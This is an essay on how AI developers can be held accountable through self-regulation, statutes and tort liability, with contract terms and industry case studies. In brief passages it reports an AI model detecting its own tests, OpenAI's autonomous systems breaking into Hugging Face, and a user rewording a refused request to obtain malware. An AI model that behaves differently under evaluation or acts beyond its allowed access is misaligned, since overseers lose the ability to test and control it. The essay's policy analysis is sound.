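# Self-regulation, mandatory rules and liability for AI developers

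## What accountability, self-regulation, obligation and liability mean

General-purpose AI systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, whereas most earlier commercial AI did one job, such as screening job applicants. Each system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that a company derives, or "trains", from huge collections of text and other data. The company that trains a general-purpose model is its developer. A company or person that uses the model in a product or service is a deployer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Frontier AI is therefore a part of general-purpose AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term in the same way.

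People can use AI systems to do harm, and the systems can also do harm by malfunctioning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI tools in real cyberattacks. A developer can be held accountable for such harm in three main ways. Self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own safety rules. Mandatory obligations are duties that a legislature imposes and a public authority enforces, and they apply before anyone is hurt. Liability means that injured people can make the company pay afterwards. A country can use all three at once.

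### Four questions about accountability

In everyday speech, accountability means little more than good conduct. The Dutch public administration scholar Bovens gave it a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which writers on AI have since borrowed. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional association. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing over information. He also did not count openness as accountability, because a company may publish a great deal that nobody in particular is responsible for examining.

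Any accountability arrangement can be described by who answers, to whom, by what standard and with what consequence. Mashaw's *Accountability and Institutional Design* (2006) lists six linked questions, but these four are enough to distinguish self-regulation, obligation and liability.

Under self-regulation, a company answers mostly to its own staff or board, who judge its conduct by a standard that the company wrote and can change. Frontier developers usually set out this standard in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that falls short faces informal consequences, mainly bad publicity. A company can create a real forum by inviting an outside auditor to judge it, and Bovens allows for such self-imposed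 obligations, but the company can usually end the arrangement.

Under a mandatory obligation, a company covered by a statute must answer to a public authority for meeting a standard set in the statute or in the authority's rules. The authority can punish a company that does not comply. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples: safety standards, with officials monitoring compliance, and licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it develops or releases an especially risky system.

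Liability means that a person injured by a company can sue it, and the company must pay them compensation if they win. The legal standard is often very general, such as "reasonable care", and a judge or jury decides what it required in the particular case only after the harm has happened.

### When each instrument applies, and who enforces it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before harm and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. Fines and criminal penalties are also relevant because they make mandatory obligations enforceable.

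| Instrument | When it applies | Who enforces it | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Before harm, with internal review after an incident | The company or its industry | Damage to its reputation, internal discipline |
| Mandatory obligation | Before harm | A public authority | Inspections, orders, refusal of a licence |
| Fine | After a breach, whether or not anyone was hurt | A public authority | Payment to the state |
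| Criminal penalty | After an offence | Public prosecutors | A fine, or prison for individuals |
| Liability | After harm | The victim, through a court | Payment to the victim |

A fine and an award of damages may cost a company the same amount, but different events trigger them. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required test even if the model never hurts anyone, while a careless developer owes no damages unless its model causes injury. The line between before and after is also less sharp in practice than in the table, because a company that expects to pay later may change what it does now. Bovens observed that many officials likewise adjust their policies in anticipation of a bad verdict.

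Legislatures can also offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has met stated conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "carrot", with companies accepting outside audits and making public disclosures in exchange for immunity. The "stick" is ordinary lawsuits, and the "net" is a no-fault compensation scheme, which pays victims quickly without anyone having to prove who was at fault.

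### What a victim has to prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the law recognises. Tort law lets the injured person, the plaintiff, sue whoever wrongly caused the injury, the defendant, even if the two never had a contract. Judges developed most of it case by case. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, so each of the fifty states has its own related version. Congress can displace state law with federal law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption.

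The most common tort is negligence. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road breaches the duty of reasonable care that drivers owe pedestrians. If the driver hits a pedestrian as a result and breaks their leg, the breach has caused damage for which courts will award money.

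To prove causation, the plaintiff must show two things. The first is that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. A driver's phone use, for example, did not cause the injury if the pedestrian leapt in front of the car too late for any driver to stop. The second is proximate cause, meaning that the breach led to the injury directly enough for it to be fair to hold the defendant responsible. Courts usually judge this by whether the injury was foreseeable, so defendants are typically held responsible for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, but not for remote or freakish ones.

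Personal injury and property damage can readily be the basis of a negligence claim. Courts have been more reluctant to hear claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, and emotional injury alone qualifies only in narrow circumstances.

A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore what the victim lost and can include money for pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved outrageously, the court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish or deter. If several wrongdoers contributed to one injury, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them, who must then pursue the others for their shares. These rules don't help a victim whose defendant is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages that a court could order.

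### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Courts consult precedent, expert opinion and industry custom, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts treat a failure to follow common safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness. A breach of a safety statute carries even more weight. Courts can therefore use both voluntary standards and mandatory rules to judge what a careful company would have done.

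Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but not carelessness. Courts apply strict liability mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think releasing a frontier model could conceivably qualify, but they add that judges rarely extend the list.

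Product liability covers makers and sellers whose defective products injure someone. The victim can be a buyer or a third party, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes. Courts developed the modern rules from the mid-twentieth century onward because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, injured people found it hard to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a bottle when it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. When the claim is that the design itself was unsafe, courts in many states apply a test close to reasonableness, which makes the claim resemble negligence.

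It is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product" under product liability law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that no state court had clearly decided the matter for software in general, and concluded that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers under existing law. Even if models are products, product liability would not cover harms that occur without a sale, such as when thieves steal a poorly guarded model or a developer's own internal use of a model goes wrong.

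Much of what these rules deal with is what economists call external harm, which falls on people other than the company that causes it and which the company does not pay for. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) uses drivers and pedestrians, and polluting firms and nearby residents, as examples of accidents between strangers. The residents buy nothing from the polluting firm, so they cannot bargain with it or take their business elsewhere. If a court makes the firm pay for their losses, the harm is no longer external in this sense, even though the residents may still be ill.

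### Why general-purpose models are harder to place

A company that builds software to screen tenants knows what the software is for, usually knows its customers, and can test it on the very task it will perform. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why little of this applies to general-purpose models. One such model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use has its own dangers. A regulator who wants a single rule for the model has little to base it on except technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to what people will do with it. Tests before release have a similar weakness, because they measure general abilities, which are often only loosely linked to how the model behaves in a particular hospital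 or bank.

The developer is also rarely the only company involved. Another firm may fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a special purpose; a third may build it into an application, and a fourth may run that application for the public. Outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a bad outcome, a difficulty that Bovens, writing about government departments, called the problem of many hands. In ordinary supply chains, product liability law makes every seller liable to the victim, and the sellers settle among themselves who finally pays. But a firm that supplies only a component is generally liable only if the component was itself defective, if putting it into the larger product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. These tests depend on being able to identify the component afterwards, as one can with a brake in a car. Fine-tuning changes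 the model itself, and Wang and colleagues expect courts to need long and expensive inquiries into who changed what.

Developers also have users who mean harm. No one holds telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone, or computer makers for crimes researched on a laptop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to blame the creators of tools with many lawful uses. The comparison favours AI developers only up to a point, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, whereas a telephone maker cannot control what its customers talk about. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of that control on release. Wang and colleagues still do not think that developers should escape responsibility for what happens downstream.

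### A hospital attacked with AI-written malware

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model with weak safeguards. The model refuses a plain request for malicious software but complies when the user rewords it. A criminal uses it to write malware that wipes a hospital's records and ruins some of its equipment. The hospital cancels operations and loses income, and a patient treated too late suffers lasting injury. Neither the hospital nor the patient has ever dealt with the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the attacker builds a computer worm.

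Prosecutors can charge the criminal if the police find them, but the criminal may well be abroad and have no money. Prosecutors would pursue the developer only for something far worse than ordinary carelessness.

Under *self-regulation*, the developer had to do whatever its own policy promised before release. A demanding frontier safety framework would have committed it to testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks and delaying release until the safeguards worked. A vague framework would have committed it to very little, and a company with no framework would have had no commitments to break. After the attack, the developer may investigate, repair the safeguards and publish its findings, but the framework gives the hospital no right to any of this or to compensation.

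*Mandatory obligation.* A statute could have required the same tests and safeguards, and a regulator that knew the safeguards were weak could have acted before any criminal discovered the weakness. After the attack, the regulator investigates. If the developer broke a rule, the regulator can fine it, but the money goes to the state and the hospital still bears its losses. If the developer complied with every rule but the rules were too lax, it faces no penalty.

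Under *liability*, the developer owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people its activities foreseeably put at risk. Before release, nobody gives it specific instructions, so it must judge for itself what a jury might later think reasonable. After the attack, the hospital and the patient can sue.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiffs would first argue that the developer owed hospitals a duty because they are foreseeable victims of malware. They could try to prove breach by showing that competitors' safeguards would have stopped the reworded request. Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiffs must first find out that this model was involved, and the developer will reply that the criminal could have written the malware without help or with another company's model. The developer will also argue that the criminal's decision to attack was an intervening cause, which breaks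 the link between the developer's conduct and the injury. Courts today tend to accept that defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is difficult to argue when developers themselves have published warnings about cyberattacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes confining the defence to sophisticated attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which would rule it out here. The patient's injury and the ruined equipment are straightforward to claim as damage, but the income from cancelled operations may be harder to recover.

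If a court applied strict liability, the plaintiffs would not have to compare the developer's safeguards with those of competitors, but the disputes over causation would remain. Under product liability, they would have to persuade the court that the model is a product and that weak safeguards are a defect. Courts in different states may disagree on this, as they have about gun manufacturers, whom some courts have shielded from liability for shootings even where the misuse was foreseeable. If the plaintiffs win in a state that applies joint and several liability to such a case, they can collect the entire award from the developer, which would then have to recover the criminal's share from the criminal.

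## The claim that companies should guarantee the safety of what they build

A demand that AI companies guarantee the safety of their models can mean either that the companies must make sure the models do no harm or that they must compensate anyone the models harm. A parent who guarantees a student's rent gives only the second kind of guarantee, promising to pay the landlord if the student doesn't.

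A guarantee of safety can mean a promise that a product won't cause harm, or a promise to pay for any harm it does cause. No developer could honestly make the first promise about a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses to test and some of its users mean harm. A company can make the second promise even about a product it knows will sometimes fail, so the serious argument is mostly about paying for harm.

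### What a developer could promise

The guarantees a company could give differ mainly in who can rely on them. A warranty is a promise to the buyer that a product has a stated quality, with a remedy if it does not. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, typically what a customer has to pay when a third party sues. Neither directly protects anyone outside the contract, such as a hospital attacked with AI-written malware.

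A developer could help strangers harmed by its model by waiving legal defences. For example, it might announce that it will never argue in court that a criminal's decision to attack breaks the link between its model and the injury. A victim, such as a hospital, would still have to sue, and the developer would still need the money to pay. A bond (money the developer sets aside beforehand) or an insurance policy would provide that money.

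Under a binding promise to stop, a developer commits to withholding or withdrawing a model if tests reveal a specified danger, and someone outside the company can enforce that commitment. The promise does not compensate anyone for harm, but it is the closest realistic thing to a guarantee that no harm will happen. A frontier safety framework is weaker because the company can change it.

### The argument from risk, profit, knowledge and control

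The case for making developers pay has five premises:

1. The developer creates a risk to other people by training and releasing a model.
2. It profits from doing so.
3. It knows more about the risk than anyone else.
4. It can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else.
5. Whoever is in that position should bear the cost when the harm occurs.

The first four claims are factual, and the fifth is a moral principle that connects them to the conclusion. Creating a risk and profiting from it matter for fairness, because it seems wrong to keep the gains from an activity and leave the losses with strangers. Knowledge and control matter for prevention, because making someone pay for an accident is more likely to prevent the next one if they can do something about it.

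It is hard to deny that developers create risk, but that alone doesn't show that they should guarantee the safety of what they build. Kitchen knife manufacturers also create risk, and few people think they should compensate stabbing victims.

The claim about profit also applies to deployers, which earn money from the products they build on a model, and users benefit too. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects developers to pass the cost of liability on to customers through higher prices. If they can, the people who benefit from AI end up paying for its accidents, and the developer's role is mostly to collect the money.

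Developers know how they trained a model, what their tests found and which safeguards tend to fail. They usually know much less about the patients and staff of a hospital that uses it, so the premise about developers' knowledge holds for the model's general abilities but often not for a specific use.

The premise about cheap prevention is the strongest, at least for severe harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. A safeguard in the model can therefore reduce several risks at once, while deployers and users would often act too late or on too small a scale. But deployers can sometimes prevent everyday mistakes more cheaply than developers. For example, having a clinic's doctor check each answer may cost less than making the model reliable in every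 branch of medicine.

### Four hard cases

*A user defeats the safeguards.* The criminal in the hospital example did this by rewording a request. Two parties can both be responsible for one injury, so the criminal's choice does not by itself clear the developer. Weil also distinguishes AI developers from gun makers. Nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards meant to block only harmful uses. They know some users will get past these safeguards. The argument for making the developer pay is much weaker if the injured person is the user who deliberately got around them, because that person accepted a risk that the hospital never did.

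When a deployer removes a model's safeguards, responsibility depends largely on whether the developer allowed it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which Google updated in March 2026, let companies building on its Gemini models lower the safety settings where their use required it, and allowed Google to review the resulting applications. A developer that permits such changes and can review the result keeps considerable control. If a deployer instead removes safeguards secretly and in breach of its contract, the premises place responsibility on the deployer, because it created the new risk, knows the most about it and could have avoided it at no cost.

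When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can alter the model. The developer may earn nothing from the download and cannot see or stop what follows. But it controlled the decision to publish and could have tested how easily others would remove the safeguards. The case for a guarantee rests almost entirely on that decision. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even for harm from a somewhat modified version, but not for more indirect effects. For example, if a published model helps rivals catch up and a leading company responds by carelessly rushing out a product, the victims of that product could not realistically sue whoever published the first model.

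*No known method could have prevented the harm.* The most important objection to a guarantee is that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil quotes a 2024 letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic made a version of this objection, describing AI safety as a field whose best practices "are the subject of original scientific research". The company proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this contributed materially to the harm.

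Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If the best known methods may not be good enough, a company that pays only when it falls short of them has little financial reason to do better. The developer could also have avoided the harm by waiting to release the model until the methods improved, though this would have delayed the model's benefits.

I think Weil's reply establishes that the developer had a choice, but not that it chose wrongly.

 

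Releasing a model that helps millions of people may be the right decision even if it injures a few of them. The remaining argument for a guarantee is fairness, since somebody has to bear the loss and the injured person had no say in the release and no share of the profits. The public also benefits, so it could bear the loss instead, through a no-fault compensation scheme of the kind Haykel describes. If developers financed the scheme, it would come close to a guarantee.

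### Many hands and small firms

Another objection is that too many companies contribute to an AI product for one of them to answer for it. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none is held accountable. But this is also a reason for a guarantee, because it gives the victim one known company to claim from, as under joint and several liability. The drawback is that the developer has to cover the other companies' shares when they have no money.

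A guarantee could also drive out small firms. A large company can pay claims from its own funds, while a small one needs an insurer or a bond. Weil answers that liability slows development only when expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. That argument holds if a company's income roughly reflects the good it does, but a research group that gives its model away collects almost none of the benefit and would still owe the full cost of the harm.

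Losing small developers would also matter for safety because it would concentrate power, which the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put among the five most severe AI risks. A guarantee that applied only to frontier developers would avoid much of this problem. Small deployers might even gain from it, because their contracts with developers now leave them with much of the risk.

### What developers accept in their contracts

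Individual users get almost no guarantee. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, ChatGPT comes "as is", without any promise of quality, and people use its output at their own risk. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the user's last twelve months of payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a similar limit, but count six months of payments instead of twelve. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 under either contract. Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it for claims arising from their use, which OpenAI requires only of businesses. Both companies apply these terms only as far as the law allows, and some jurisdictions do not allow all of them.

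Business customers get slightly more protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* again offer the service "as is" and cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees, even for negligence and strict product liability. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI warranted that its service would match its documentation, but did not promise that the answers would be correct or harmless. The agreement also capped liability at twelve months' payments, except for gross negligence (extreme carelessness). OpenAI has since replaced it, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the 2026 version keeps the twelve-month cap.

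Developers do give one substantial guarantee, which covers claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party*, Microsoft, Adobe, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered this protection by the end of 2023, though generally not to users of free versions. These companies promise to pay if their models reproduce a protected passage, even though no developer can be certain that this will never happen, so technical uncertainty alone evidently does not rule out a guarantee.

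OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also withdraw the indemnity from a customer that disabled or ignored relevant safety features, a condition that would suit the case of the deployer who removes safeguards. A developer could offer protection against physical injury on the same condition, although the losses might be far larger and harder to predict. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers such protection in these contracts.

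The company and the customer indemnify each other, but for different things. In Google's case, the customer's indemnity comes from a clause in Google's general terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, and Google's indemnity comes from its list of protected cloud services.

| Company | What it covers for a business customer | What the customer covers for the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Intellectual-property claims about the service and its output | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
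| Anthropic | Intellectual-property claims about paid, permitted use and its output | Claims related to the customer's or its users' inputs, or to prohibited use |
| Google | Intellectual-property claims about listed cloud AI services | Legal proceedings arising from unlawful use or a breach of Google's terms |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers use indemnity clauses in business contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a strict liability bill that would void such clauses.

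The charge fits OpenAI's 2025 agreement well. Suppose a startup builds a hospital scheduling application on an OpenAI model, the model makes a mistake, and an injured patient sues OpenAI. The patient never signed the agreement, so its liability cap does not limit the patient's claim. But the startup must cover OpenAI's costs, because the claim relates to the startup's application and the indemnity clause makes no express exception for a fault in the model. The amount the startup owes is unlimited, since the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the startup sues OpenAI for its own lost business, it will usually recover nothing, because the agreement excludes lost profits except in a few cases such as gross negligence.

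Anthropic's clause is narrower. The customer pays for claims related to inputs or prohibited use, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. But every output responds to some input, so a court could read the clause broadly. Google's clause applies only if the customer uses the service unlawfully or breaches Google's terms, and the startup in this example has done neither. The charge is therefore too broad to describe all three companies' indemnities. An indemnity from a startup with no money is also worth little, and the developer may have to pay the patient anyway.

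Contracts also make users responsible for the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases. OpenAI's November 2026 terms do this for actions its agents take on users' behalf, and Anthropic has a similar rule for consumers. Users decide what an agent may access and what to ask of it, but they cannot inspect or repair its underlying model.

### Whom experts hold responsible

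The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed responsibility mainly with developers and governments. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so 34 to 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks.

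For each risk, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant compared developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

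These ratings support the premises about risk and control more than they support a duty to compensate victims. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating of all three. An expert could give developers a 5 because they are best able to fix a problem, without thinking that they should compensate every victim. The panel also leaned towards people already concerned with AI risk, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot determine how each actor should be held accountable. They doubt that voluntary action will be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while the benefits go to society at large.

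## Self-regulation and how AI companies' promises have held

Saeri and colleagues' doubts about voluntary action apply more to some kinds of self-regulation than to others. A single company can write its own policy, an industry can adopt a common code, or an industry body can write rules that a government agency approves and enforces. These arrangements differ in who can change the rules and what happens to a company that breaks them.

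### Company policies, industry codes and supervised bodies

Each frontier safety framework is a single company's policy. Under an industry code, by contrast, competitors agree on common rules, usually through a trade association, and can complain about a member that ignores them. The association's last resort is expulsion, which matters little if the company can operate without membership. Frontier developers have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety practice and coordinates some risk management, but it has no legal authority over its members.

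The best-known government-supervised industry body in the United States is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the brokers that buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. The Harvard law student Mark Thomas describes how it works in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Brokers pay for FINRA through fees. Its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. FINRA drafts the rules, and the SEC can reject or change them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major rewrite needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

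FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them permanently. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Every brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade, so a permanent bar closes the business. This membership requirement is the main difference from a trade association, whose members can leave.

### The case for self-regulation and the objections to it

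Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies' own rules will be better informed than a statute, because companies know more about their systems than any regulator, and more up to date, because companies can change their rules faster than a legislature can. They also argue that companies will keep these rules without anyone having to punish them, because a company whose product does harm will lose its reputation and its customers.

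AI companies do largely know more about their systems than regulators do. Thomas notes that the details a regulator would need, such as how a company trained a model and what its tests found, are either trade secrets or understood only by insiders. Government pay and hiring rules also make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. But a company's knowledge protects the public only if the company acts on it, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether it does. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the New York Times later reported, from company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months earlier and that the company had ignored them.

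Companies can change their rules quickly. Thomas points out that a rulebook for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. But a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one, and competition gives it a reason to loosen it. Suppose two developers would both like to spend an extra two months on testing. If only one does, the other releases its model first and takes customers, investors and researchers. Each may therefore skip the extra testing, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

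In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In July 2026, 1,224 people working at frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and they asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

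Reputation seems to have some effect. On 28 September 2026, with the Hugging Face breach still in the news, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes similar pressure in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

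But customers and recruits can punish a developer only for what they notice and care about. The hospital attacked with AI-written malware wasn't the developer's customer, and those who are may care more about how well the model writes software. 80,000 Hours also describes an earlier Astra model whose outside testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time. OpenAI had already paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, at considerable expense, to tighten security and run more tests, but it still released the model.

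A company usually faces no penalty for breaking its own policy. But the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and some plaintiffs now allege in court that companies broke their safety claims. A company can reduce both risks by promising less, or by changing its policy before it would have to break it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

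Older industries offer some evidence on how much these objections matter. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Canadian manufacturers responded with a code called Responsible Care, and at the end of the 1980s the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow guiding principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for companies that fell behind.

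The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American factories, members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that factories have had to file with the government since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

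Companies choose whether to join, so a comparison of this kind has to separate the effect of membership from the type of company that becomes a member. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to do this using characteristics that the companies had before the programme began. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, during a period when plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year.

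The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company gains from advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, a code without penalties helps companies do what is already in their interest but does much less to prevent harm to others. Similarly, an AI developer has strong reasons to stop a model from deleting customers' files, and weaker ones to stop it from helping a criminal attack a hospital.

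### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators did better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of that year the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches the operators at work and looks for weaknesses, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public does not see the grades, but the companies' chief executives learn how everyone did at their annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company with a bad grade pays more.

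The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which gave each of them a stake in how the others behaved. Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

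In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the US commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. Over the same period, he said, a typical plant's output rose from 63% to more than 91% of the electricity it could have produced running constantly at full power.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so members can't be compared with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the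 steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the federal regulator had noticed for years.

Still, there are good reasons why peer pressure would work better among nuclear operators than among chemical companies. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation after Bhopal, so that alone can't explain the difference. But nobody inspected them, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little. INPO inspected its members' plants, and a chief executive whose plant had done badly had to face the other chief executives. For much of INPO's history, most operators were also local monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices, so a company did not lose customers to a rival when it shared its safety lessons or shut a reactor for repairs.

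Operators also knew that a federal agency could close their plants. The government does not supervise INPO the way it supervises FINRA. Thomas says the industry created INPO after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. But at Peach Bottom, years of criticism from INPO achieved little until the regulator closed the plant.

Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and an incident at one can cause political trouble for all of them, as the Hugging Face breach did. But frontier developers compete directly for customers, and as of December 2026 no US federal agency has a comparable power to shut down an unsafe model.

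### The 2023 White House commitments

The first large test of AI companies' promises began in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments, which included having people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

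In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

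The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last at 13%, though it had the least time to meet them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The Forum's members are the large developers that the commitments fit best and that have the most staff to carry them out, so the gap doesn't show that membership improves behaviour.

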